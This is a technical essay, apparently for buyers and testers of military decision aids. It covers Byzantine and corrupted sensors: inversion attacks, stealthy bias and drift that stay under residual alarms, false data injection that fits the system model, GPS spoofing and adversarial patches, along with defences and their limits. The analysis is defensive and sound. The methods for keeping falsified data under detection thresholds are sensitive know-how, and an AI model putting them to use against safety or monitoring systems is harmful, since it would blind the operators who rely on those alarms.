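An attacker does the most damage to a plain majority vote by inverting every report, but if the decision rule can reverse a source's reports, he does more damage by making them useless. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines* (2015) has a similar result for larger networks, where attackers sometimes do more harm by minimising the information in their reports than by always flipping them. A tester who only tries total inversion may therefore be testing an adaptive system on its easiest case.

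It also matters whether the uncertainty is about each report or about the source as a whole. If a sensor reverses each report at random, its reports are useless. But suppose an installer had an even chance of wiring it backwards. The crew would also learn nothing from its first report, but they could check the sensor against a few aircraft they had already identified. From then on, its reports would be as useful as those from a correctly wired sensor.

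### How many corrupt sensors blind a network

In the classical theory, many sensors each send a one-bit verdict to a fusion centre, and some are Byzantine, meaning they may send any report. Marano, Matta and Tong analysed this problem under the Neyman-Pearson criterion, which seeks the highest detection rate within a limit on the false-alarm rate. They assumed that the attackers know the truth. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013) point out in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* that real attackers lack this knowledge, though assuming it gives a useful bound.

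The best-known result is that detection errors can keep falling exponentially only if fewer than half of the sensors are Byzantine. *Capacity of Cooperative Fusion in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors* summarises the earlier proof.

Kailkhura and colleagues derive the same limit for a fusion centre that minimises its overall probability of error. In their model, a share α of the sensors is corrupt. Each corrupt sensor forms its own verdict and may then change it. It turns "no" into "yes" with probability P₁₀, and "yes" into "no" with probability P₀₁. The fusion centre is blind when a "yes" is equally likely whether or not the target is there, and this happens when

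α = 1 / (P₁₀ + P₀₁)

If corrupt sensors flip every verdict, both probabilities are 1 and the blinding share is 50%. If they flip 80% of verdicts in each direction, the share rises to 62.5%. If they turn every "no" into "yes" but leave "yes" unchanged, the attacker must corrupt every sensor to blind the fusion centre. A blind fusion centre can only base its decisions on prior information. If 95% of aircraft in the area are friendly, for instance, its best option is to call every aircraft friendly.

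The calculation is the same as for three sensors. If a fraction α of the sensors are corrupt, and they flip both kinds of verdict equally often, a report from a randomly chosen sensor is inverted with probability α times the flip rate. When this probability reaches 0.5, the network is blind, meaning its reports carry no information about the truth.

An attacker who controls more than half of the sensors makes a mistake by flipping every verdict. If 80% of the sensors always invert and the fusion centre knows it, Kailkhura and colleagues show that the centre's best rule is to reverse the vote, so that few "yes" reports count as evidence for a target. The attacker should instead flip only 62.5% of the verdicts from its sensors. On average, half of all verdicts are then flipped (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), and the reports give the centre no information about the target.

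These results depend on several assumptions:

- The sensors are equally accurate, and their errors are independent once the truth is given.
- Corrupt sensors observe as well as honest ones, and each attacks independently.
- Nobody tampers with the fusion centre or with honest sensors' messages.
- The centre knows what share of the sensors is corrupt, but not which ones.

A warship's sources violate most of these assumptions. Radar and IFF equipment differ in accuracy, one fault can affect several sources, and an enemy can coordinate its attacks. *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (2013) relaxes a different assumption by allowing reports to take more than two values, such as "friendly", "hostile" and "unknown".

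**Attackers who know the truth need fewer sensors.** Suppose they make every corrupt sensor report the opposite of the truth. If a share α of the sensors is corrupt and honest sensors are right 90% of the time, a randomly chosen report is right with probability 0.9(1 − α), which falls to 0.5 when α is 44%. If honest sensors are right only 60% of the time, corrupting 17% of the sensors, or about one in six, could blind the network. A vendor who cites the 50% limit for weak sensors should therefore also state what it assumes the attacker knows. *The Internet of Things* (2018) gives the one-half limit for "vector observations", where each sensor has several measurements. That is consistent with this arithmetic, because the share needed to blind the network approaches one half as honest sensors approach perfect accuracy.

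**Small networks lose accuracy well below the limit.** With one inverted sensor in three, the majority is right 82.8% of the time. With the same share inverted in a network of nine, it is right 91.3% of the time. The one-half limit marks the point at which adding sensors stops helping, so being below it does not guarantee that an aid with only three sensors will be accurate.

**The most damaging attack may flip only one kind of verdict.** Kailkhura and colleagues give an example where the target is present 90% of the time, and each sensor detects it 80% of the time and raises false alarms 10% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know the fusion rule should turn "yes" into "no" and leave "no" alone. A "no" is already wrong twice as often as it is right (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 against 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09), so flipping it would help the defender. They also find that against a majority rule, within certain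 limits on α, the best attack may flip one kind of verdict or both. A tester should therefore try flipping only "yes", only "no", and both.

### Learning to trust, ignore or reverse

If the accuracy of each source is known, a fusion centre can do better than count votes. For sources that err equally often in both directions, the best rule weights each report by ln(r / (1 − r)), where r is the source's accuracy. A source that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, a coin toss gets zero, and an inverted source that is right only 10% of the time gets −2.20, which reverses its vote. This is a simple case of the Chair-Varshney rule. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) notes that the information the rule needs is rarely available, so in practice the system would have to learn the weights.

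The system can learn a lot from how often sources agree. In the three-sensor example, two honest sensors agree 82% of the time (0.81 + 0.01), while an honest and an inverted sensor agree only 18% of the time. After 50 aircraft, the honest pair would have agreed about 41 times, and the inverted sensor would have agreed with each of them about 9 times. The inverted sensor would clearly stand out, even if nobody found out which aircraft were hostile.

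Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use a similar idea to train simulated robots from the judgements of several experts. An expert sees two attempts at a task and picks the better one. The system learns a score for each attempt and, at the same time, a trust value for each expert. It models the probability that expert k prefers the first attempt as

σ(αₖ × ΔR), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

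Here ΔR is the first attempt's score minus the second's, and αₖ is the trust value (not the share α above). If the first attempt scores two points higher, the model predicts that the expert will prefer it 88% of the time with a trust value of 1, 50% with a value of 0, and 12% with a value of −1.

After each answer, the system compares its prediction with the expert's choice and adjusts his trust value. If an expert keeps preferring the attempt with the lower score, his trust value falls below zero, and the system then counts his answers in reverse. If he answers at random, his trust value drifts towards zero. The adjustments are larger when the two scores are far apart, because a mistake about an obvious case reveals more about the expert.

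In one simulated manipulation task with three reliable experts and one who always favoured the worse attempt, the system succeeded about 85% of the time. A version trained on the true scores succeeded 100% of the time. A method that filters out suspicious answers reached roughly half the system's success rate, and two other methods stayed near zero.

A consistent adversary can even be more useful than a random expert. On a walking task with 500 comparisons, a group with two reliable experts, two random ones and one adversary scored 533. The score was 263 when a third random expert replaced the adversary. This matches the table for a, because answers that are always reversed preserve information that random answers destroy. The evidence is thin, though, with five runs per setting and the adversary giving an advantage in three of the four matched comparisons. All the experts were simulated,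 with fixed habits.

### Why reversal needs a reliable majority or a reference

Agreement shows which sources belong together, but not which group is right. Suppose sensors A and B agree 82% of the time, and C agrees with each of them 18% of the time. C may be inverted, or A and B may both be inverted while C is not. Both cases produce the same pattern of agreement, so more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

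Guessing wrong makes the majority vote less accurate. If A and B are inverted and the system reverses C, all three votes are inverted and the majority is right 2.8% of the time, compared with 17.2% if the system had left C alone.

Hosseini and colleagues prove a version of this for their method. If every score and every trust value changes sign, the model predicts the same answers. They resolve this ambiguity by assuming that reliable experts outnumber adversarial ones. The first adjustment is in effect a vote, because the system begins with all scores at zero and equal trust in everyone.

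With three reliable experts and one adversary, this version learned the right ordering in all 200 runs, but with one reliable expert and three adversaries it never did. In a larger experiment with ten experts, it was right about 99% of the time when the reliable experts outnumbered the adversaries, and close to chance when the numbers were equal. Random experts hardly affected this threshold.

However, the reliable majority has to take effect at the start. When the researchers began with large random scores instead of zeros, the system found the right ordering in only 36% of runs with three reliable experts and one adversary, because the random scores already favoured one side before any expert answered. A buyer should therefore ask for results from many training runs.

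A shared cause can also make most of the reports wrong. If one software defect inverts six reports, they will outvote five correct ones. An aid with three sources needs at least two of them to be reliable, which can be a lot to assume.

If the crew know that A is honest, they can use it as a reference and reverse any source that agrees with it only 18% of the time. This works even if B and C are both inverted, and it returns the vote's accuracy to 97.2%. The reference could also be a set of aircraft whose identity the crew have confirmed in some other way. If a source is equally likely to be honest or inverted before the check, one wrong answer about a confirmed aircraft makes the odds 9 to 1 that it is inverted, and three wrong answers in a row make them 729 to 1. The confirmation must not depend on the source being checked or on anything that feeds it.

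Hosseini and colleagues leave such outside references to future work. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* describes a related defence, in which the fusion centre compares each sensor's reports with the statistics expected of honest reports and excludes any sensor that departs from them. The centre can then decide correctly even if more than half of the sensors are corrupt, but it must have learned those statistics while the sensors were honest.

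### How much to believe one expert

A system with only one expert cannot check that expert against a majority. *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses between actions with unknown payoffs. The learner also sees an expert's results, but not the actions that produced them. A learner that assumes the expert always picks the best action settles on whichever picture of the world best explains those results. An adversary can therefore mislead the learner by showing it results that fit a false picture. If the share of false results is large enough, the learner ends up "confidently wrong".

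Suppose an inverted source reports three times that a friendly aircraft is hostile, and the other evidence is evenly balanced between friendly and hostile. A decision aid that assumes the source is 90% accurate, with independent errors, will calculate odds of 729 to 1 that the aircraft is hostile.

Now suppose the aid allows a 5% chance that the source is inverted. Three "hostile" reports then have a probability of 0.95 × 0.729 + 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.693 if the aircraft is hostile, and 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.729 = 0.037 if it is friendly. The odds are about 18 to 1, and they never exceed 19 to 1 however many times the source repeats the report, because the aid's confidence that the aircraft is hostile cannot exceed its 95% confidence in the source. A tester can check for this ceiling by feeding an aid the same report again and again.

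Jarne Ornia and colleagues let the learner revise his beliefs about the world and about the expert's habits together. At each step he estimates whether the expert's result or his own would teach him more, and uses that one. They tested this with an expert who chose the best action half the time and a random action otherwise. Where the expert's results could in principle identify the best action, a learner who trusted the expert completely kept making poor choices, while one who modelled the expert's habits came to rely on his own experience.

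That experience is the trusted reference here, but a warship's crew will have much less of it because they cannot try out engagements to see which were mistakes. The method also assumes that the expert has fixed habits and cannot fabricate results. An enemy who waits for the right moment violates the first assumption, and one who replays an IFF reply violates the second.

### A source that is honest until the decisive moment

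Suppose a source reports honestly on 100 aircraft and inverts its report on the 101st, which is the one that matters. A majority vote is right 97.2% of the time on the first 100 and 82.8% on the last. Its average accuracy over all 101 aircraft is 97.06%, so a tester who looked only at the average would see almost no change.

Learned trust can make this attack much worse. An attacker who knows the truth can make his source more accurate than the honest ones for a while. Once it has been right 99% of the time, its weight is ln(99) = 4.60, which is more than the combined 4.39 of the two honest sensors, at 2.20 each. If the attacker then makes it report the opposite of the truth, the system is certain to be wrong, while a plain majority vote would still be right 81% of the time.

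A simple defence is to cap every source's weight so that two others can always outvote it. When the source is genuine, the cap lowers accuracy only slightly. Relying only on a source that is right 99% of the time gives 99.0% accuracy, while a capped vote between it and two independent sources that are each right 90% of the time gives 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.99 = 98.8%. Losing 0.2 percentage points in ordinary use seems worthwhile for a decision aid that an enemy has reason to attack.

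Trust also falls slowly. If a source has been right on 90 of 100 aircraft and then starts to invert every report, its overall accuracy takes about another 100 aircraft to fall to 50%. A system that counts only the last ten reports will react sooner, but it will also downgrade honest sources after a run of bad luck. Both methods need somebody to establish the truth afterwards, or other sources to compare with.

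Occasional lying is also hard to detect. Shalom, Leshem and Scaglione (2019), in *Localization of Data Injection Attacks on Distributed M-Estimation*, report that attackers could defeat an earlier detection measure by mixing normal behaviour with false data, and they propose a replacement. In the experiments by Hosseini and colleagues, experts who switched at random between normal and reversed answers ended with trust values near zero or slightly positive, so the system mostly ignored them. But the method gives each expert a single trust value for all situations, so an expert who lied only about the rare cases that mattered would probably keep a high one.

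A source's track record cannot reveal its first lie, but other reports on the same aircraft may. In the three-sensor example, two sensors agree and an honest third contradicts them in 9% of cases. If the third sensor knows the truth and reports the opposite, this happens in 81% of cases. If the aid shows the commander that a normally reliable source now disagrees with all the others, he has some warning before he decides.

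## Theory: a source that is wrong by a steady or growing amount

Suppose three radars measure the range to a target 1,000 m away. Two report 998 m and 1,003 m, and the third, which has a continuous bias, reports 1,060 m. Fusing the readings by taking their mean puts the target at 1,020 m, while taking the median, or middle reading, puts it at 1,003 m.

Poor calibration or an enemy could cause such a bias. *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (Fang, Blum and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who records a radar's pulse and plays it back late. The radar works out range from the pulse's travel time, so the attacker can set the error by choosing the delay. An extra 0.4 microseconds adds 60 m to the measured range.

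### What the median protects against, and what it costs

If the third radar reported 10,000 m, the mean would jump to 4,000 m and the median would still be 1,003 m. With one bad reading in three, the median always lies between the two good readings. An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad readings that can push it arbitrarily far. One bad reading can do this to a mean, however many sensors there are, while a median takes two bad readings out of three, or about half in a large group.

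The median is less accurate than the mean when no sensor is faulty. If the three radars have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 m, the mean has a standard error of 5.8 m and the median 6.7 m. With many sensors, the median's standard error is about 25% larger than the mean's, so a system that uses medians needs about 57% more sensors for the same accuracy. With three radars, the median's standard error is only about a metre larger, which seems a small loss of accuracy in return for protection against an unlimited error.

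Small biases get through almost unchanged, however. The table gives the average effect of a bias in one of the three radars.

| Bias in one radar | Average shift of the mean | Average shift of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 3.3 m | 3.1 m |
| 30 m | 10 m | 5.5 m |
| 60 m | 20 m | 5.6 m |
| 1,000 m | 333 m | 5.6 m |

With a bias of 10 m, the third radar still supplies the median reading fairly often, and the result then has the same error as that radar. With a very large bias, the third radar always reads highest, so the median is the higher of the two unbiased readings. The typical (root-mean-square) error is then 10 m, the same as for one unbiased radar.

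Fang and colleagues add that the median and similar methods cannot guarantee an accurate result when nobody knows how many sensors are corrupt. The median also needs several sensors that measure the same thing, which many systems do not have.

### Alarms based on residuals

A system with only one sensor can check each reading against a prediction that a tracking filter makes from its earlier estimates. The difference between the reading and the prediction is called the residual. The filter corrects its estimate by a fixed share of the residual, and this share is called the gain. While the sensor is working correctly, the residuals scatter around zero. The system raises an alarm when a residual exceeds a threshold, which the designer sets to keep false alarms acceptably rare.

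If residuals have a standard deviation of 10 m and the alarm is set at 30 m in either direction, an unbiased sensor causes a false alarm about once in 370 readings. A sudden bias of 60 m would almost certainly trigger the alarm on the first reading. But a filter with a gain of 0.2 moves its estimate a fifth of the way toward each new reading, so its average residual falls from 60 m to 48, 38, 31 and 25 m over the next four updates. The alarm soon stops, and the estimate settles 60 m from the truth.

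Dong and Teixeira (2026), in *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, found a similar pattern in a simulated six-room building where the attacker controlled three of the five temperature sensors. They used a Kalman filter, the standard tracking filter, which sets its gain from the expected noise. A carefully chosen set of constant biases triggered the alarm only briefly, but a random set that did about as much damage to the estimate kept the alarm on.

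They then redesigned the filter so that the hardest bias to detect would leave as large a residual as possible. The new versions raised the alarm at once and kept it on, even against the attacks they were worst at detecting. However, a filter designed for the long run is less able to detect a bias when it first begins, and the ordinary Kalman filter is the best design for that moment. The method also needs an accurate linear model and a list of the sensors an attacker could reach. A simpler measure is to keep any alarm on the display until somebody investigates it, and a tester can easily check whether an aid does this.

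### Slow drift

A bias that grows slowly may never cause a large residual. Suppose a sensor's readings drift by 1 m per update and the filter has a gain of 0.2. For simplicity, assume that the filter already knows how the target moves, so it estimates only position. Assume also that the residuals are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 m.

At each update the filter corrects a fifth of the gap between its prediction and the reading. Four fifths of the gap remain, and the sensor drifts another metre, so on average

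new residual = 0.8 × old residual + 1 m

The average stops changing when r = 0.8r + 1, which gives r = 5 m. It reaches 4.5 m after ten updates. From then on the estimate stays about 4 m behind the false readings. After 300 updates the sensor is wrong by 300 m and the estimate by 296 m.

An alarm set at 30 m does little to reveal this drift. With an average residual of 5 m, the noise must add at least 25 m in the direction of the drift or 35 m in the opposite direction to trigger the alarm, which happens in 0.64% of readings. Over 300 readings, the crew would see about two alarms, compared with about one from a sensor without drift, so they would have little reason to react.

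Averaging works much better. The mean of 36 independent residuals has a standard error of 10 / √36 = 1.67 m, so a drift that averages 5 m over those residuals is three standard errors from zero. An alarm set at three standard errors would miss that drift about half the time, because noise is as likely to lower the measured average as to raise it. With 64 residuals, an alarm set at three standard errors would catch it 84% of the time.

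A slower drift takes longer to detect and does more damage in the meantime:

| Drift per update | Average residual | Residuals needed to reach three standard errors | Drift over that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 10 m | 9 | 18 m |
| 1 m | 5 m | 36 | 36 m |
| 0.5 m | 2.5 m | 144 | 72 m |
| 0.1 m | 0.5 m | 3,600 | 360 m |

At one update a second, detection in the last row takes an hour. In practice it might never work, since ordinary imperfections in the filter's model could easily produce an average residual of half a metre.

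A cumulative-sum test removes the need to choose a window. It adds each residual, minus a fixed allowance, to a running total that cannot fall below zero. With an allowance of 2.5 m and an alarm at 100 m, a standard approximation suggests that the test would detect the 1 m drift about 37 updates after the residual had settled at 5 m. If it watched for drift in one direction, it would give a false alarm about once in 2,000 updates. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) describes the test as more sensitive to small, persistent deviations than checks on single readings.

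Some tests that use many residuals still perform poorly. The common chi-squared test squares each residual, which discards its sign, and adds the squares. In units of the noise variance, the 1 m drift raises the expected total over 36 residuals from 36 to 45. The total's standard deviation without drift is about 8.5, so the drift shifts it by only about one standard deviation, compared with three for the plain average. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) describes the limiting case, in which readings become so frequent that the test measures only the scatter of the residuals and a drift does not affect it.

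Research on drones is consistent with this arithmetic. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) reports that residual detectors respond well to abrupt offsets but don't raise an alarm for a long time under slow drift. In *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026), a monitor that smoothed the residuals caught slow satellite-navigation spoofing in all 20 simulated runs at every drift rate tested. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor which test the alarm uses, and over how many readings.

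### False data that fits the system's own model

The drift example depends heavily on the assumption that the filter estimates only position. Many trackers also estimate speed. Such a filter would treat a steady drift of 1 m per update as real movement, and its average residual would eventually return to zero. Averaging 36 residuals, or any larger number, would then not reveal the drift.

*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) proved a general version of this result. In a small example, two aircraft fly on the same bearing from a ship, at ranges of 1,000 m and 1,400 m. Sensor A measures the range of the first, sensor B the range of the second, and sensor C the 400 m between them. An attacker wants the second aircraft to appear 60 m further away.

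If he changes only B, the readings become 1,000, 1,460 and 400, which disagree by 60 m. An estimator that minimises squared errors spreads the 60 m over the three sensors, leaving a residual of 20 m on each. If he also changes C to 460, the readings agree and the residuals are zero.

In general, a linear system's model is

z = Hx + e

where x is the true state (here, the two ranges), z is the list of readings, e is the noise, and the matrix H turns any state into the readings it should produce. The attacker picks the error c that he wants in the estimate and adds Hc to the readings. The estimate moves by exactly c, so the readings that the system expects move by Hc. The actual readings have also moved by Hc, so the residual is the same as before. If the original readings did not trigger the alarm, the altered ones will not trigger it either, and the error can be as large as the attacker likes.

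The attacker does not need to control every sensor. Liu and colleagues show that if there are m readings and n unknown quantities, an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 readings can always create some undetected error. In the aircraft example, that is two of the three readings. Far fewer can be enough if each unknown affects only a few sensors. In a simulated power grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker could usually put a chosen error into one chosen quantity by corrupting 10 meters.

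The researchers acknowledge serious practical obstacles. The attacker must know the grid's current configuration, which changes often, and reach meters that are frequently in protected places. An experienced operator may notice something odd. The result also relies on a linear approximation, which becomes less accurate on large grids.

A buyer can use the same mathematics for defence. If the trusted sensors alone can determine the whole state, false data from the others cannot change the estimated state and still fit the model. In the example, protecting A and B would be enough, because the attacker could then alter only C, and a false reading from C would be inconsistent with A and B.

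Machine-learning detectors can miss these errors too. Fang and colleagues point out that detectors trained on normal sensor data will accept a false track if a real aircraft could have flown it. They add a second check that compares each reading with a prediction based on earlier accepted readings. In their experiments, this worked almost as well as knowing which sensors were under attack, as long as the attacker did not know about the check. They designed further checks for attackers who know about it. A tester should still try very slow drifts, because an error that passes once becomes part of the next prediction.

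### How many corrupt sensors a system can correct

A system may be able to detect an error without being able to identify the faulty sensor. If A, B and C report 1,000 m, 1,460 m and 400 m, any one of them could be wrong by 60 m, and the readings don't show which.

Correcting the error takes more redundancy. Control engineers call a system observable if its readings over time determine its state. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) proved in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* that a system can recover the true state with q corrupt sensors if and only if it stays observable after any 2q sensors are removed. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) had already given an equivalent condition in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*.

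The factor of two comes from an ambiguity. Suppose two possible states would produce different readings on only 2q sensors, and an attacker corrupts q of these to match the false state. The other q still match the true state and the remaining sensors fit both, so no method can identify which q sensors are corrupt.

The three radars at the start of this section can correct one corrupt reading, because any two can be missing and the third still measures the range. Sensors A, B and C cannot, because one of them alone does not determine both ranges. The condition also means no system can guarantee recovery once half its sensors are corrupt.

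The number of corrupt sensors a system can tolerate also depends on what each sensor measures. Suppose a system tracks an aircraft's range and speed with three radars that measure range and two that measure only speed. To tolerate two corrupt sensors, it would have to be able to determine both range and speed after any four were removed. The remaining sensor could be one that measures only speed, which cannot determine range, so the system tolerates only one corrupt sensor. A vendor that only counted sensors might claim it tolerates two, because two is fewer than half of five.

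Fawzi and colleagues prove that "almost all" linear systems reach the maximum of just under half, but they mean systems whose equations contain arbitrary numbers. Engineered systems often have sensors that do not respond to some quantities, as in this example, so a buyer should ask for the calculation.

In the worst case, the direct method checks every combination of sensors: 32 for five sensors and more than a billion for 30. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (2021) gives a much faster method for systems in which no two independent patterns of motion evolve at the same rate. This condition excludes a tracker that uses identical equations for two aircraft.

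Even when recovery is possible, finding the true state can be hard. The ideal method is to find the state that explains the readings with the fewest corrupt sensors, but this is generally impractical for large systems. Fawzi and colleagues propose minimising the sum of absolute errors instead, which computers can do efficiently, although it may tolerate fewer corrupt sensors. For the readings 998, 1,003 and 1,060, this gives the median, 1,003, whereas minimising the sum of squared errors gives the mean.

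Later work changes some of the assumptions:

- *Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks* (2015) finds the same maximum when the attacker switches between sensors over time.
- *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) needs the system to stay observable after the removal of only q sensors, but it succeeds only when the candidate states that fit the equations of motion all agree.
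- *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) notes that exact recovery under the 2q condition assumes no noise.

The last point matters most for bias. With noisy sensors, a system that meets the condition can reject a bias of 1,000 m, but it cannot reliably remove a bias of 5 m from readings that scatter by 10 m.

### The four-tank experiment

Teixeira, Shames and colleagues tested bias on real equipment in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012). A remote computer controlled the pumps for four connected water tanks over a wireless network. It also ran a Kalman filter and raised an alarm if the residual grew too large.

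The attacker added a bias to one sensor's reading and another to one pump's command. The researchers had calculated the pair of biases that would move the water levels furthest while keeping the final residual within the alarm limit. The attacker introduced both biases gradually, moving each one 5% of the remaining distance to its full value at each step.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 70 s | The attacker starts to add the biases |
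| About 225 s | Tank 4 overflows, and the attacker starts to remove the biases |
| About 350 s | The water returns to its original level |

The tank overflowed about two and a half minutes after the attack began, and the alarm never sounded. The attacker needed to know how strongly a constant bias would affect the water levels and the residual, but did not need to see live readings.

The gradual start helped to hide the attack. Dong and Teixeira use a measure of detectability that depends on the square of the residual's shift. By that measure, a bias that starts at 5% of its final size is 1/400 as detectable at the first step as one that starts at full size. Once both have reached full size, they are equally detectable.

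This is good evidence that a residual alarm can stay silent while damage occurs, but it comes from one run on a small rig, and the researchers chose the alarm margin for illustration. The attacker also controlled a pump, so the result does not show that a biased sensor alone could have caused the overflow. The rig had only two sensors, so no method could have guaranteed recovering the true state with one of them corrupt. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) extends the 2q condition to false commands. The remaining sensors must determine the state even when it is unknown what twice the number of corrupted actuators are doing.

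A commander who acts on a decision aid's display can complete a feedback loop like the one in pump control. If a biased track leads the commander to turn the ship, the next readings will reflect both the bias and the turn.

### Bias compared with inversion

A crew can correct a known bias as easily as a known inversion. If a radar reads 60 m too far, for example, they subtract 60 m. If they do not know which sensor is wrong, they need a reliable majority or an outside reference to correct either kind of error. Bias and inversion differ in how easily a system can detect them, how quickly they do harm, and how much extra sensors help.

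**Detectability.** An inverted sensor contradicts the working ones, and in the earlier three-sensor example it clearly stood out after 50 aircraft. How easily a bias can be detected depends on its size compared with the noise. A sudden 60 m error stands out on the first reading, a drift of 1 m per update takes dozens of readings to detect, and a drift that looks like real movement may never show up in the residuals.

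Inversion does its full damage with the first false report, whereas a slow bias is harmless until it is large enough to change a decision, which gives the crew time to notice it. A yes-or-no answer can then change abruptly from right to wrong. Suppose an aid labels an aircraft friendly only while it is inside an agreed return corridor, and a returning jet is flying 150 m inside the edge. If the sensor's reading drifts outwards by 1 m per update, the filter with a gain of 0.2 will place the jet outside the corridor after about 155 updates. The aid will then stop labelling the jet friendly, although it is still inside the corridor.

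Extra sensors help more against a large bias in one sensor than against an inverted sensor. With one inverted sensor in three, a majority vote makes about six times as many errors as when none is inverted. With one heavily biased radar in three, the typical error of the median reading rises only from 6.7 m to 10 m.

A second sensor is also particularly useful against drift. When a filter checks a drifting sensor against its own predictions, the residual is only 5 m, because the predictions drift too. A second radar that isn't drifting differs from the first by about 300 m after 300 updates. Comparing the two works even if the false track looks like real movement.

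The comparison fails if both radars share the cause of the error, such as a faulty gyrocompass that shifts both bearings by the same angle.

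## Attack tests on recognition, navigation and sensor fusion

Mathematical theory puts limits on the damage a corrupt source can do, but a buyer also needs to know how a particular product behaves when somebody corrupts its inputs. To find out, testers run the system on clean inputs, then on corrupted ones, and then a third time with a defence added.

Suppose an aid identifies 95% of aircraft correctly on clean inputs, 40% under attack, and 90% under the same attack once the vendor has added a defence. The vendor will want to quote the 90%, but the buyer also needs a fourth test, against an attacker who has adapted to the defence. Accuracy in that test could be close to 90%, or worse than with no defence at all.

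### Attacks on images and satellite navigation

An attack on an image can be digital or physical. In a digital attack, the tester changes pixels after the camera has taken the picture, and so controls exactly what the model receives. In a physical attack, the tester changes the scene, for example by sticking a printed patch on a vehicle. The patch then has to work despite variations in distance, angle and light.

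The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for tools to test both kinds through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme, announced in 2019. One tool, Armory, runs a chosen attack against a chosen defence and can repeat the run under the same conditions. Another is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences that began at IBM. GARD researchers also released APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places.

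APRICOT used patches designed to make an object detector report something that was not there. The patches were designed with full knowledge of the three detectors they targeted. Keeping a patch effective outdoors was difficult, but some still produced the intended false object, occasionally on a detector other than the one they targeted.

APRICOT is a fixed set of attacks, since the patches in its photographs cannot change. Armory allows a harder test because a tester can write a new attack for each defence. If a vendor claims to have used the GARD tools, the buyer should ask which of these two tests it ran.

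In a 2013 test of a physical attack on navigation, Todd Humphreys and his students from the University of Texas at Austin sent false GPS signals to a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with the captain's agreement. Their briefcase-sized transmitter first imitated the genuine satellite signals and then overpowered them. The team slowly shifted the position the ship's receivers calculated.

On the electronic chart, the yacht appeared to have drifted a few degrees off course, so the crew steered back to the line. Each correction turned the yacht away from its real course. After several corrections, it was on a parallel track hundreds of metres from the planned one, while the chart still showed a straight line. No alarm sounded on the navigation equipment.

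This attack applied a continuous bias, and the crew completed it by reacting sensibly to a false display. The yacht had no special defence for the team to adapt to, but the team kept the shift slow enough to look like the effect of wind or current. That would also have made the shift hard to detect by comparing the compass heading with the displayed track, since a cross-current produces the same mismatch.

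The test involved only one yacht, so it gives no success rate. The team also worked from the yacht's deck, close to the antennas, whereas a wartime spoofer has to overpower the genuine signals from further away.

### Attackers who know the defence

Fang and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains by knowing the defence. Their system estimated a simulated vehicle's position from 50 sensors, up to 40 of which the attacker controlled. Their defence checked each reading against a prediction. When the attacker did not know about this check and made each corrupt sensor report a randomly chosen vehicle trip, the system's error matched that of an ideal estimator that used only the uncorrupted sensors, even with 40 sensors corrupt.

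In the next test, the attacker knew exactly how far a reading could stray from the prediction before the check rejected it, and put all 40 false readings just inside that limit. The attacker also chose the sensors whose genuine readings would have pulled the estimate most strongly in the opposite direction. The error rose to 3.8 times that of the ideal estimator.

Fang and colleagues responded with a second check, which compares the spread of accepted readings with that of clean training data and discards the surplus wherever too many bunch together. It removed almost all the bunched false readings. But an attacker who knows about the check can spread out false readings so that no bunch is large enough to trigger it, starting with the places where they do the most damage.

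The next table compares the defences, each against the attack that harms it most. Errors are scaled so that 1 is the first check's error when nobody attacks. The percentages are settings of the second check, and lower settings are stricter.

| Defence | Error with no attack | Error under the worst attack on 40 of 50 sensors |
|---|---|---|
| First check only | 1.0 | 37 |
| Both checks, 80% | 1.8 | 20 |
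| Both checks, 60% | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Both checks, 40% | 3.2 | 4.1 |

The strictest setting shown cuts the worst error by almost nine tenths but triples the error when there is no attack. Fang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy without an attack as slight. That fits their tests with noisier sensors, where the 80% setting raised the no-attack error by only 9%, but the worst attack in those tests still produced an error of about 25. A buyer has to decide how much everyday accuracy to give up for protection that may never be needed.

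These figures are better evidence than most because the researchers calculated the worst attack on each design, which a tester who tries only a few attacks can miss. They also ran a long attack in which all 40 false readings pushed the estimate in the same direction at every step. At the 60% setting, the error after 300,000 steps was 3.2 times the error after 150. At one reading per millisecond, the rate they give for their main tests, 150 steps take 0.15 seconds and 300,000 take five minutes. An acceptance test should therefore last about as long as the mission.

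The result would not transfer easily to a warship. The simulation used clean training data and 50 equally accurate sensors that all measured the same thing with independent errors. Three sources give too few readings to judge whether the readings cluster.

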